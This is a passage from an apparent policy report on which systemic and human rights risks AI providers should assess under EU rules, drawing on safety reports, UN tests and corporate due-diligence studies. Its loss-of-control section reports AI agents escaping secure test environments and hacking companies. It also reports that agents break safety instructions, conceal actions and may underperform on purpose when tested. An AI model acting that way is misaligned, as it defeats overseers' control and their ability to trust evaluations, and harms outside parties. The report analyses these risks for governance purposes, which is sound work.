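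However, providers mostly assess models they have not yet released. Discrimination by last year's model makes discrimination by the next one likely, but not certain, because the provider may have fixed the fault or introduced a new one. Studies of bias also often measure how a model treats invented people, and harm such as losing a job happens only once an employer uses the model. The argument also no longer applies only to discrimination and privacy, because some of the risks that CDT Europe called speculative have since caused actual harm.

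### Cyber offence

CDT Europe's claim about missing evidence is most clearly out of date for cyber offence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, found that criminals and state-associated groups were using general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report treats the effect on the number of attacks as uncertain. AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger, and better detection could explain some of the increase security firms had observed.

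The report also described attacks without human help as still rare. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds* quotes the report's explanation that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". At that point, a sceptic could still describe AI as a useful assistant for people who would have attacked anyway.

That position became much harder to defend in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. An open letter summarised by Uuk says that AI systems also attacked European IT systems, and argues that systemic risk changed dramatically this year. Its signatories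 want stricter enforcement, so they have a reason to emphasise the change. But OpenAI, which has no such reason, gave GPT-6 Astra its highest risk rating for cybersecurity.

Models therefore add to the risk of cyber-attacks, and some of the resulting harm has already happened. The incidents are much weaker evidence about the most severe attacks, such as one that shuts down intensive care units across a country. An assessor could reasonably judge another break-in almost certain and still have little idea how likely mass deaths are. A single probability for "cyber offence" would hide that difference.

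### Loss of control

The Hugging Face incident also changed the evidence on loss of control. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that current systems lacked the ability to escape human control in a lasting way. Agents failed on longer tasks and lost track of what they were doing, although the length of the tasks they could manage had been doubling about every seven months. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, two older models were good at obtaining computing power but less consistent at other steps towards copying themselves. Experts' views ranged from thinking loss of control implausible to thinking that it could lead to human extinction.

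The *International AI Safety Report* named three conditions for loss of control. An AI system must have sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reported that similar conditions had all been present in the Hugging Face incident. The panel's most immediate explanation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and also led the safety report, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

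The *International AI Safety Report* uses "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, while the panel uses it for any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. People stopped the Hugging Face incident, so it does not meet the report's definition. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

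CDT Europe's 2024 claim that loss of control lacked clear evidence is now only partly true. Researchers have a real case of agents acting against their developer's intentions and harming another company, but they still can't estimate the probability of a permanent loss of control. CDT Europe's complaint about the concept is also still partly justified, since two expert groups defined it differently within a year.

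Tests that find no danger have also become less reassuring. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) says that models may recognise when they are being tested and could deliberately perform worse in tests for dangerous capabilities. A low score might mean that a model can't do something, or that it held back. Providers should be more careful than they were in 2024 about treating a low score as evidence that harm is unlikely.

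### Biological misuse

The evidence on biological misuse has grown too, but it is less clear. The usual method is an uplift study, which compares people who have a model's help with people who have only the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that earlier studies found either no effect or a small one that was generally not statistically significant. These studies had few, possibly unrepresentative participants, and the models they tested soon became outdated. In a more recent study, models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Another study found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

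In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. OpenAI called its decision precautionary and said that it lacked definitive evidence. These decisions are not evidence that an attack is likely. Some experts still think that most novices would struggle to obtain the equipment and regulated materials or to do the laboratory work.

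There is therefore now some good evidence of marginal risk, at least for models without safeguards. But nobody can calculate the probability of an attack from a score on a virology test, because it also depends on how many people want to carry one out and whether the safeguards work. Researchers have sometimes bypassed these safeguards. An assessor who multiplied probability by severity could still put this risk almost anywhere on the list, while one who ranked by severity would put it near the top.

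Evidence on harmful manipulation, the other specified risk, is also mixed. The same report found that, in experiments, AI-generated text could change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. It described real-world use for manipulation as documented but not widespread. Ranking manipulation above discrimination would be difficult to justify on evidence alone.

### Discrimination and privacy

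Better evidence for catastrophic risks does not make discrimination or privacy harms less likely. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported growing evidence that poorly designed or tested AI systems can contribute to discrimination. It also found that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so the same model protects speakers of those languages less. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* reports that the panel also identified large-scale surveillance as a threat to privacy.

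This evidence also has gaps. The panel's finding on discrimination covers AI systems in general, so it does not show how often the most advanced general-purpose models cause discrimination. One of CDT Europe's privacy examples was a Dutch decision against Clearview, a facial recognition company, which is only indirectly relevant to a language model. Researchers have good evidence that models can be biased and can repeat personal data, but much less on how many people have lost a job or had their privacy violated as a result. An assessor can be fairly confident that discrimination will cause some harm but not of the total amount, whereas the possible harm from a pandemic is easier to describe than its probability.

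CDT Europe's preferred order is therefore hard to defend now, at least for cyber offence, which already has victims and could have very severe consequences. Its objection to leaving out discrimination and privacy is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on catastrophic risks being unlikely. The capability condition in Article 3(65) remains a separate legal obstacle.

Anyone who uses evidence to revise the list should also consider who has been collecting it. The *International AI Safety Report* covered bias and privacy in its 2025 edition but dropped them in 2026 to concentrate on emerging risks, so their absence doesn't mean the problems have shrunk. The Code could create a similar gap. Signatories must test for cyber offence even if they consider the risk low, and each assessment adds to the evidence, whereas a signatory that screens out discrimination may add none. In a few years,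 discrimination could be less well documented than the four specified risks partly because providers had no duty to measure it.

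## Judging severity for a model rather than for a use

A provider has to assess its model before release, when no outside company is using it yet. But how much harm a fault does often depends on how the model is used. If a model sometimes misplaces a decimal point when it translates, a tourist using a holiday app may overpay for lunch, while a nurse using a hospital app may give a child ten times the right dose. Companies that oppose a longer list of mandatory risks can argue that the hospital, not the provider, is able to judge severity here.

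### The objection and its premises

The UN tests measure harm to people rather than faults in software. One argument is that the same fault does very different amounts of harm in different uses, and the provider of a general-purpose model can't know those uses in advance. If so, the provider can't apply the tests before release, and whoever puts the model to use has the duty to judge severity.

BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) gives good support for this. BSR is a non-profit consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It found scale and remediability very hard to judge for generative AI as a whole, because both vary so much with context. It also says that model developers are several steps removed from users and may know little about the fields in which people use their models. For example, a chatbot for schoolchildren should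 never write "I will kill you", but a novelist may need that sentence, so a developer that trained its model never to write it would make the model worse for fiction.

However, that example is about mitigation, whereas the dispute over mandatory categories is about assessment. The developer can measure how often the model threatens a user who says she is nine, even though it shouldn't remove the sentence altogether.

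The premise that a model's uses are unknown is also too strong. BSR describes OpenAI as the data supplier, model developer, app developer and deployer for ChatGPT, so OpenAI can see a good deal of what people do with its models. Most large providers also have earlier models on the market, and BSR suggests estimating scope from current usage.

The objection would also exclude risks that the Code already makes mandatory. A model that is good at virology may help a vaccine laboratory or a terrorist, and the provider doesn't know which of them will sign up, so it writes scenarios. Assessing discrimination is harder, but not impossible. A defender of the short list could fairly point out that one terrible scenario is enough to justify testing for biological weapons, whereas bias may do moderate harm in thousands of ordinary uses, which are much harder to survey.

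### Decisions that the provider makes

BSR divides the industry into data suppliers, foundation model developers, downstream developers (who build products on a model), deployers and individual users. For each group, it lists decisions or omissions that could lead to harm, which it calls "risk pathways". The pathways for foundation model developers concern safeguards, training methods, evaluation, model design, release and transparency.

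Some of these decisions affect rights long before anyone chooses a use for the model. In a facial analysis model, the choice of loss function, the formula that defines an error during training, can change how accurately the model recognises skin colour. A model trained on a single measure of human preference may not reflect the range of human opinion. BSR also warns that many evaluations measure capabilities instead of effects on people, which can give everyone further down the chain a false sense of security.

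Training data is partly the supplier's responsibility. BSR gives the example of historical medical records that understate women's pain and could skew a model trained on them. But the developer buys the data and can insist on better data. Retraining is expensive, so a clinic that later discovers the problem can't easily correct it.

BSR mostly holds model developers responsible for part of a harm rather than all of it. Preventing hate speech, for instance, may take cleaner datasets, further training of the model and better filters in the app. These are jobs for different companies, so each can blame another. BSR reports that some deployers refuse to spend money on safety because they believe it is the developers' job, while others lack the skills or information to do the work.

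BSR's treatment of apps that "undress" women in photographs is more debatable. It lists these apps under downstream developers, who chose to build them, but it also says that their number rose sharply after model developers released open image models. BSR counts release among model developers' decisions, so by its own scheme they share some of the responsibility.

Some faults are also easier to find at the level of the model. A firm with 40 applicants for a job can't tell whether its software ranks one ethnic group 5 per cent lower, because chance could easily produce that difference. The provider can find out by testing the model on thousands of invented applications. The Digital Omnibus has removed one legal obstacle to such work. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), providers of AI models may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity,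 where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases, but they are not required to do so.

### Cause, contribution and direct linkage

The UNGPs were written for chains of companies, and they distinguish three ways a company can be involved in a harm. The table applies BSR's summary of these to recruitment software that gives lower scores to applicants with foreign names.

| Involvement | What the company should do | Example |
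|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop or prevent it, and provide a remedy if it has happened | An employer rejects applicants because of the software's ranking |
| It contributes to the harm | Stop or prevent its contribution, use its leverage to reduce the rest, and provide a remedy if harm has happened | A software company sells the tool without testing it for bias |
| It is directly linked to the harm through a business relationship | Use its leverage; it may also choose to help with a remedy | A provider warns the software company about the bias, and the company ignores the warning |

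Leverage is a company's ability to change the behaviour of whoever is doing the harm. A provider that rents out access to its model has plenty of leverage over its customers because it can cut them off, but a provider has almost none over someone who has downloaded its model.

A provider can move from one row to another. If it knew that its training data had made the model biased and kept quiet, it would be hard to describe the provider as merely linked to the rejections, because contribution includes enabling others to do harm. BSR says that such judgements depend on the situation.

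The user in this example is an employer, so the UNGPs apply to it in full. They don't apply in the same way to a private person. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague causes the harm, but he answers for it under criminal and civil law. The UNGPs still apply to the companies whose tools he used.

These distinctions determine who should stop, who should put pressure on others and who should provide a remedy. Companies should look for the harm in every case, because due diligence under Principle 17 covers all three kinds of involvement. A provider therefore can't justify leaving discrimination unassessed by saying that employers are the ones who discriminate. It also can't stay in the bottom row by never testing, because BSR counts incomplete evaluation among the ways developers create risk.

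### A model-level test with news headlines

In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) tried to turn the UN tests into measurements of a model. In their method, evaluators first choose a setting and a task in which the model's output could affect people's rights, giving priority to tasks that are common, affect many people or affect vulnerable people. They then define what a bad output would be and design metrics for how bad it is (scale), how often it occurs (likelihood) and which groups it affects (scope). Finally, they interpret the results for each right and rate the risk.

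The researchers chose political journalism for their case study, focusing on Donald Trump's false claim in a September 2024 presidential debate that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. They asked five models to write headlines for 14 news articles from outlets as different as Fox, the BBC, Russia Today and The Haitian Times. Newsrooms already use models for this task, and many readers see only the headline. The researchers used 12 versions of the instruction, some of which asked for a "clear, unbiased" or "factual, informative" headline. They also tried xAI's Grok but left it out because its output was rarely coherent.

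They looked at two rights. For access to information, they sorted headlines by whether they said outright that the claim was false, cast doubt on it indirectly, or left it uncorrected, and counted how many of the uncorrected ones mentioned ethnicity or immigration. For freedom of thought, they placed each headline on a left-right scale, using a numerical representation of its meaning, and checked whether it was more partisan than the journalists' original or leaned the other way.

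| Model | Said the claim was false | Left it uncorrected | Uncorrected headlines that mentioned ethnicity | Made the headline clearly more partisan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65.8% | 13.8% | 72.8% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 12.8% | 51.9% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 17.7% | 71.8% | 2.0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 48.2% | 24.8% | 69.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 23.3% | 62.9% | 5.8% |

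Across all models, 53.3 per cent of headlines corrected the claim outright, 28.2 per cent corrected it indirectly and 18.5 per cent did not correct it. Only 0.2 per cent reversed the political slant of the original. Every model mentioned ethnicity more often than the journalists had, by 58 to 69 percentage points. Gemini changed the framing most and GPT-4o least, though the difference was small (0.546 against 0.486 on the researchers' measure).

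Raman and her colleagues judged Claude the best at correcting the claim but worried that it mentioned ethnicity so often when it failed. This looks less bad after accounting for how often Claude corrected the claim. Uncorrected headlines that mentioned ethnicity made up about 10 per cent of all Claude's headlines, compared with about 17 per cent of LLaMA's and 7 per cent of GPT-4o's.

For the models as a group, the researchers rated the risk to access to information as medium in scale, high in scope and medium in likelihood. They rated the risk to freedom of thought as high in scale, medium in scope and high in likelihood. These ratings involve a lot of judgement. The high likelihood rating for freedom of thought is surprising, because only 3 per cent of headlines became clearly more partisan. It seems to be based on how often the models mentioned ethnicity. The high scale rating is based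 on how important access to information is for independent thinking, which comes close to ranking the right instead of the harm.

### What the metrics leave out

Raman and colleagues leave remediability out of the metrics because it depends on the person or organisation using the model, not on the output. An editor at one newspaper may catch a false headline before publication, while another newspaper may have no editor on duty. They return to remediability at the final stage and call it limited for both rights, because many readers see headlines on social media and never see the correction, and a first impression is hard to change.

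Scope can also be only partly judged from outputs, because an evaluator can't tell from a headline how many people will read it. The researchers used mentions of ethnicity and immigration as a proxy for harm to a particular group. A test of outputs alone can therefore measure how bad they are and how often they occur, but the evaluator needs knowledge of the setting to apply the other two UN tests.

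A provider can still assess remediability to some extent. It knows that nobody can reverse a death, whichever hospital uses its model. It also makes some decisions that affect remedies, such as whether to make outputs traceable to accounts. In a model-level assessment, the provider could state the conditions under which a harm would be remediable, such as a person checking every rejected application, and pass them on to the companies that build on the model.

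The study does show that a factor relevant to severity can be measured before a newspaper deploys a model. All five models received the same articles and instructions, yet LLaMA left the false claim uncorrected almost twice as often as GPT-4o. The automatic labels matched human ones only about 79 per cent of the time, so labelling errors could explain small differences, such as the one-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude, but they are less likely to explain the larger gap between LLaMA and GPT-4o.

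But the study covered only one task, in English, about one event, and nobody measured the effect on readers. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so the results can't be used to judge current ones. The researchers accept that their metrics may not transfer to healthcare or law. They consider the narrow focus appropriate because a company needs conclusions only about its own use. This approach works well for a newspaper, but a provider whose model has thousands of uses would have to pick a few to test, and could sensibly start with those where a fault would do the most serious harm.

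### Sexual images and the three tests

The objection is much weaker when the output itself is the main source of harm. Non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material are the clearest examples, although the Code lists them only among the risks to consider in screening.

On scale, the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describe non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence that may cause serious and lasting psychological harm, and child sexual abuse material as a grave threat to children's safety and rights. These descriptions are a legislature's judgement rather than a measurement, but it would be difficult to argue that either harm is minor.

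Both also rate as severe on irremediability. Once classmates have copied a fake nude of a girl, no website can retrieve every copy, and a conviction won't restore her life at school. An image does less damage if its maker deletes it without showing anyone, but a provider can foresee that some users will share what they make.

Scope is the least certain of the three, because the available evidence is more about the supply of tools than about victims. BSR reported the sharp rise in "undress" apps. The day after the EU's ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU. Neither fact shows how many people appear in the images, or how often, but the harm is severe on scale alone.

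Context still matters for sexual images of adults, because the same output can be lawful or abusive depending on consent, which a model can't determine from a photograph. For child abuse material, consent is irrelevant and the exceptions, such as police work and testing a system's safeguards, are very narrow. Wholly synthetic images of child abuse raise a different problem for the UN tests, because they may depict no real child. The recitals refer to the risk of normalising and perpetuating sexual violence, so an assessor would have to consider children whom viewers might later abuse. If the training data contained real abuse images, the children in them would be victims too.

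Providers can do a good deal about both kinds of material before release. The recitals mention cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, which are normally the developer's work. They also mention filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection and ways for people to report images, which depend more on whoever runs the service. BSR warns that downstream companies can easily undo some technical safeguards, and that a developer can do almost nothing once someone has altered an open model and released it again. The decision to release a model openly is therefore especially important for this kind of harm.

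### The ban on AI systems

From 2 December 2026, the EU banned AI systems for making this material. The ban was not in the Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus. Cuatrecasas reports that the Council added it to its negotiating position in March 2026 and that Parliament took a similar position at the same time. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than twice the maximum for breaches of the duties on general-purpose models.

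A provider breaks the ban if it puts a system on the market that is meant to produce such material. A provider also breaks the ban if the system's design or training makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, and it has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent that output. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to produce such material. For intimate images of adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people.

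The second condition for providers can apply even to a general-purpose chatbot or image generator that nobody designed for abuse. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse, including simple ways around the safeguards, before putting the system on the market. For this harm, EU law is therefore already based on the assumption that a company can judge a serious risk without waiting to see who the users are.

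The ban weakens one argument for a mandatory category in the Code. A company that runs its own image generator now has a strong reason to test it, so a second duty to assess the same risk in the underlying model might add mostly paperwork. The AI Office will often supervise both the generator and the model, because the Omnibus gives it exclusive competence, with some exceptions, over systems built on a general-purpose model when both come from the same company or group.

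But the ban applies to systems, and the European Parliament and Council state that it should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. Suppose one company trains a model on data that includes abuse material, and a small firm builds a photo app on it. The small firm is responsible for the app but can't clean data it has never seen. It needs the model's developer to have cleaned the data, or at least to say whether it did. The recitals mention open-source releases when discussing which corrective measures are reasonable, but they don't make clear whether publishing a model on its own counts as putting a system on the market. The Commission may clarify this. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), its consultation on draft guidelines for the ban runs until 8 January 2027.

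On balance, the ban strengthens the case for assessing this risk at the level of the model, at least where the developer supplies other companies. It confirms that the harm is severe and makes those companies depend on safeguards that only the developer can build in. But it doesn't show that the duty belongs in the Code. Many "undress" apps probably run on smaller image models that fall well below the threshold for systemic risk, so a mandatory category would make the largest developers test for this material but wouldn't apply to the developers of those smaller models.

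## How companies have ranked human rights risks in practice

Companies in other industries were ranking human rights risks well before any AI provider had to choose which risks to assess, and several laws now require them to. Their record shows which risks companies examine closely when they have a choice. Most of the evidence comes from companies' own publications, so researchers can usually tell whether a company claims to have ranked its risks, but not whether it ranked them correctly.

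### From a map of harms to a short list

A company usually begins by mapping its activities, sites, suppliers and customers, and the rights that each of them could affect. A large manufacturer may have tens of thousands of suppliers, so it screens them on paper before it investigates any. UN Global Compact Network Germany's *HREDD Performance in German Business* (2026), a study of 254 companies' reports under Germany's supply chain act, describes how the telecoms company freenet did this. The company flagged suppliers that were outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and sold it goods from one of 29 high-risk sectors. Its procurement staff then checked each flagged supplier for specific risks or violations. The filter takes little work, but it would miss a farm in an OECD country that mistreated migrant workers.

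Companies then rate each risk. The hospital group Helios rates how grave the violation would be, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could remedy it, and then weighs that severity against the violation's probability. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries uses the same three tests and sorts violations into "priority", "major" and "minor", the classes that auditors in its industry already use. Technische Werke Dresden, a group of municipal utilities, rates its own risks twice, with and without its existing safeguards.

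Many companies plot their ratings on a heat map, a grid with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other, coloured from green to red. To place a risk on the grid, a company must combine its ratings on the three severity tests into one number, and the formula it uses can determine how risks rank. The table shows two invented risks at a furniture factory, each scored from 1 to 5.

| | Scale | Scope | Irremediability | Average | Likelihood | Average × likelihood | Highest of the three |
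|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent fumes kill someone in the varnishing room | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.7 | 2 | 7.3 | 5 |
| The factory pays overtime late | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 5 | 10.0 | 3 |

A factory that averages the three scores and multiplies by likelihood will deal with the overtime first, because the fumes' low score for scope offsets the high score for a death. If it uses the highest of the three scores as its measure of severity, it will deal with the fumes first. This is closer to the UN human rights office's guide, under which meeting one test is enough for an impact to count as severe. INDUS, a German holding company, noticed this problem in its own scoring and classifies any supplier with an abstract risk of child or forced labour as high-risk, regardless of the calculated score.

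Companies should consult the people at risk before they finalize the ranking, because those people may know that a rating is wrong. The energy company EnBW interviews trade unions, local communities and civil society groups when it audits producers of raw materials. When Deutsche Post's auditors visit a supplier, they also ask its workers for their views.

Finally, the company publishes a short list of its salient issues. Shift's *Dissecting Human Rights Disclosure* (2020) reproduces an account by the French oil company Total. (Shift is a non-profit that specialises in the UNGPs.) In 2016, Total consulted people inside and outside the company and identified six salient issues:

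- forced labour and child labour
- discrimination
- fair and safe working conditions
- access to land
- the right to health and an adequate standard of living
- misuse of force

Total then continued to learn from human rights assessments of some of its business units, which it carried out with independent organisations such as the Danish Institute for Human Rights.

Total's six issues look as if they were chosen by severity. Misuse of force, for instance, may affect only a few people but can kill them. But all six issues can also cost an oil company money, since a village that has lost its land may block the road to the well. A reader therefore can't tell from the list alone whether Total started with harm to people or harm to the business, which issue came seventh, or how close it came to being included.

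### Studies of companies that could choose

Few companies published even this much in the early years of the UNGPs. Shift's *Failures in governance and lack of appropriate focus still common* assessed how maturely 74 of the world's largest companies reported on human rights. According to Shift's *Reporting Trends and Insights*, only 8 per cent of them, about six, explicitly named their salient issues. More than half listed certain rights without apparent reason. Shift argues that companies that choose topics by materiality often miss risks to the business too, because they do not start from where people are most at risk.

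Later evidence suggests that guidance can help. Shift (2020) interviewed four companies that had adopted the UNGP Reporting Framework, and all four had since focused their disclosure on salient issues. But four willing companies are a very small sample, and Shift was evaluating a framework it had helped create.

The latest edition of the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* covers around 100 companies in five high-risk sectors, including clothing, mining and car-making. Its researchers score each company on public documents, then let the company comment and send more evidence before they publish (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2024). Eni, Repsol and Unilever each scored 100 out of 100 for due diligence. Companies earn points for having and disclosing the right processes, so a company could score well and still rank its risks in the wrong order.

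Two of the benchmark's findings suggest that companies find it easier to examine other people's conduct than their own prices and deadlines. Only 10 per cent assess whether human rights risks come from their own business model and strategy. A clothing company that orders 50,000 shirts at two weeks' notice may be the main reason its supplier forces people to work nights, but it will not discover this by auditing the supplier. While 87 per cent of companies write human rights into their suppliers' contracts, only 39 per cent commit to responsible purchasing practices.

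People at risk often have little say in these assessments. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark 2023* (2024), the previous edition, found that most of the companies it assessed failed to include these people in due diligence.

These companies also receive unusual scrutiny, and many outside that group do almost nothing. World Benchmarking Alliance's *80% of companies fail on human rights due diligence* reports that four in five of the 2,000 influential companies in a separate benchmark scored zero on identifying, assessing and acting on their human rights risks. Some may do more than they publish, but the benchmark suggests that without a legal duty, companies usually fail by having no visible ranking rather than a biased one.

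### Germany's supply chain act

Germany has required large companies to analyse human rights risks since 2023. Under its supply chain act, a company must examine its own operations and its direct suppliers at least once a year, estimate how severe and how likely violations are, and set priorities. It must examine an indirect supplier only when it has concrete indications of a possible violation.

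A study by UN Global Compact Network Germany shows how companies responded. Its researchers examined reports for 2023 or 2024 by companies with at least 3,000 employees. They used a language model, with human review, to record which of 30 practices and four ways of checking results each report mentioned. The table gives some of the figures.

| What the company reported | Share of the 254 companies |
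|---|---|
| Analysing direct suppliers | 99.2% |
| Rating likelihood | 92.9% |
| Setting priorities among risks | 92.5% |
| Rating severity | 87.4% |
| Naming its salient risks | 87.0% |
| Getting input from people who might be harmed | 47.2% |
| Consulting worker representatives | 45.3% |
| Analysing indirect suppliers | 42.9% |
| Checking whether predicted risks came true | 28.7% |

The share of companies naming salient risks is more than ten times what Shift found in its early study. The act probably explains much of the difference, but it can't explain all of it because the two samples differ a great deal. Companies also answer a standard official questionnaire, which makes some of these practices hard to leave out.

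The figures also cast some doubt on how much companies rely on severity. More companies reported rating likelihood than severity, although severity is supposed to matter more. At least 13 set priorities without reporting any assessment of severity. The study itself departs from the UN terms in one passage, where it uses "scale" in its everyday sense of the number of people affected, although its formal definition of a severity assessment includes all three tests.

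Companies assessed familiar topics most often. The study found that 96.1 per cent assessed workplace health and safety, compared with 81.5 per cent for forced labour, 79.9 per cent for child labour and 78.7 per cent for freedom of association. Ease of measurement would explain this order well, since factories have counted accidents for generations, while managers have to ask workers whether they feel free to join a union. But a German hospital may also have good reason to worry more about needle injuries than about child labour, so the order isn't proof of bias. More companies assessed discrimination, which the act names, than either explanation might suggest, at 90.5 per cent.

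The largest gap is between direct and indirect suppliers. Suppose a chocolate maker buys boxes from a packaging firm and cocoa from a trader, who buys it from farms that use child labour. The chocolate maker has to include the packaging firm in its analysis every year because it is a direct supplier, but can leave out the farms, which are indirect suppliers, until someone brings it concrete evidence. Child labour is the more urgent concern on any reading of the UN tests, yet 57 per cent of the companies did not extend their analysis to indirect suppliers.

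This is the closest parallel to the Code's division between mandatory and discretionary categories. Nearly every company examined what the law always required, and fewer than half voluntarily went further. The sample probably makes companies look better than they are, since those with more developed systems are probably over-represented, according to the study. Cost explains part of the gap, because a company has no contract with its suppliers' suppliers and may not know who they are. An AI provider has no such excuse for leaving out discrimination, since it controls the model.

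Section 3(2) of the act also allows a company to adjust its measures to its own leverage and its position in the supply chain, factors that the UNGPs leave out of severity. A buyer that takes 2 per cent of a mine's output can therefore do less about the mine than about a workshop that depends on it for most of its orders. It is reasonable for a company to consider these factors when deciding what it can achieve, but risky to use them to decide where to look, because the people it can help least easily may be those in most danger.

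Consulting worker representatives may help companies rank risks better. Of the companies that consulted them, 58.3 per cent also checked whether the risks they had predicted came true, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others. The study suggests that consultation helps companies discover their mistakes. But much of the difference could come from how thoroughly companies report, since a thorough report is more likely than a thin one to mention both practices.

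*The impact of due diligence legislation* (Schufft, 2026) collects cases in which workers and human rights defenders around the world used the act to assert their rights during its first three years. A campaigning organisation chose the cases, so they show that the act can help people but not how often it does.

The act may soon cover far fewer companies. In July 2026, the governing parties agreed to adopt the higher EU thresholds, which would leave about 150 companies covered, according to the headline figure in van Rinsum's *Reformpaket der Koalition* (2026). The act was still in force in August, but ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reported that only 38 people at the supervisory authority were working on supply chain checks. The department is meant to have 101 posts. With so few staff, the authority can check that a report exists much more easily than whether the company ranked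 its risks sensibly.

### The EU due diligence directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, as amended in February 2026, takes a different, two-step approach to where companies must look. A company first carries out a "scoping exercise", using only reasonably available information, to find the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe. It then assesses those areas in depth. The chocolate maker would have to examine the cocoa farms if its scoping identified them as such an area, even though it has no contract with the farmers.

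The two steps closely resemble screening and full assessment under the Code, and severity already counts at the first step. In *Prioritisation under Value Chain Due Diligence*, Teixeira de Freitas explains that companies may have to set priorities both when they choose what to evaluate and when they choose what to act on. The EU legislators have applied severity to both choices. Using severity to choose what to assess extends the UNGPs, and it now has a precedent in binding law. Teixeira de Freitas also notes that it is difficult to compare the significance of different impacts, and the directive does not remove that difficulty.

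When a company can't deal with every harm at once, Article 9 of the CSDDD allows it to prioritise them by severity and likelihood. Frank Bold's *Prioritisation Under the CSDDD*, a commentary by a public-interest law organisation, stresses that these are the only two criteria. A recital rules out the company's influence over a business partner and its closeness to the harm as criteria, though German companies may take both into account. Frank Bold adds that the company must turn to less severe harms once it has addressed the worst, so it can't address only a few convenient topics.

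The 2026 amendments made three changes that matter for prioritisation:

- A company that has set its priorities under Article 9 can't be fined merely because it has not addressed a less significant harm.
- If harms are "equally likely to occur or equally severe" in several areas, the company may start with areas that involve its direct partners.
- Consumers, national human rights institutions and civil society organisations no longer count as stakeholders whom the company must consult, as ClientEarth's *Sustainability Due Diligence after the Omnibus* (2026) explains.

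The word "or" in the second change could create a problem. If the chocolate maker decided that a fatal accident at the packaging firm would be as severe as child labour on the farms, it could argue for starting with the packaging firm, even if child labour were far more likely. ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, replies that companies will find it hard to show that such different harms are equally severe, and must still assess the remaining areas afterwards. Both points are sound, but a regulator would find it just as hard to show that the harms are not equally severe, because neither the directive nor the UNGPs provides a common unit for comparing them.

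The rule on fines sensibly protects a company that ranks honestly, which would otherwise have a reason to spread its money thinly over every harm it had found. Frank Bold points out that this protection depends on correct prioritisation, and that a company can be fined heavily for getting it wrong. It therefore advises companies to record their criteria, their data, the people they consulted and their reasons. Companies are treated more leniently for harms they never found. Under a recital, a company that took appropriate measures to search has complied in full, even if it missed something.

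No one can yet say how well this works, because the directive applies only from July 2029. ClientEarth estimates that it will cover only about 1,500 companies. Member states may not impose stricter rules on identification or prioritisation in the field the directive covers.

### Fundamental rights under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives companies less choice, because Article 34 lists the kinds of systemic risk that very large online platforms and search engines must assess. CERRE's *Evaluating Systemic Risk Management Under the DSA* summarises them as the spread of illegal content, negative effects on all fundamental rights, and damage to elections, public health, security and similar areas. YouTube, for example, does not have to decide whether to assess risks to fundamental rights, which makes Article 34 the best available test of what happens when that assessment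 is mandatory.

Nineteen services published their first assessments in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute considered them an important step towards transparency, because major platforms had never before assessed and reported how they might contribute to such risks in the EU. Publication also let outsiders criticise the assessments, and within months the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group published its *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025).

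The most useful review on ranking is ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026). ECNL, a civil society organisation in The Hague, read three rounds of reports by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, focusing on fundamental rights. It judged the reports against recommendations it had helped write, so a platform could fall short of ECNL's standard without breaking the law.

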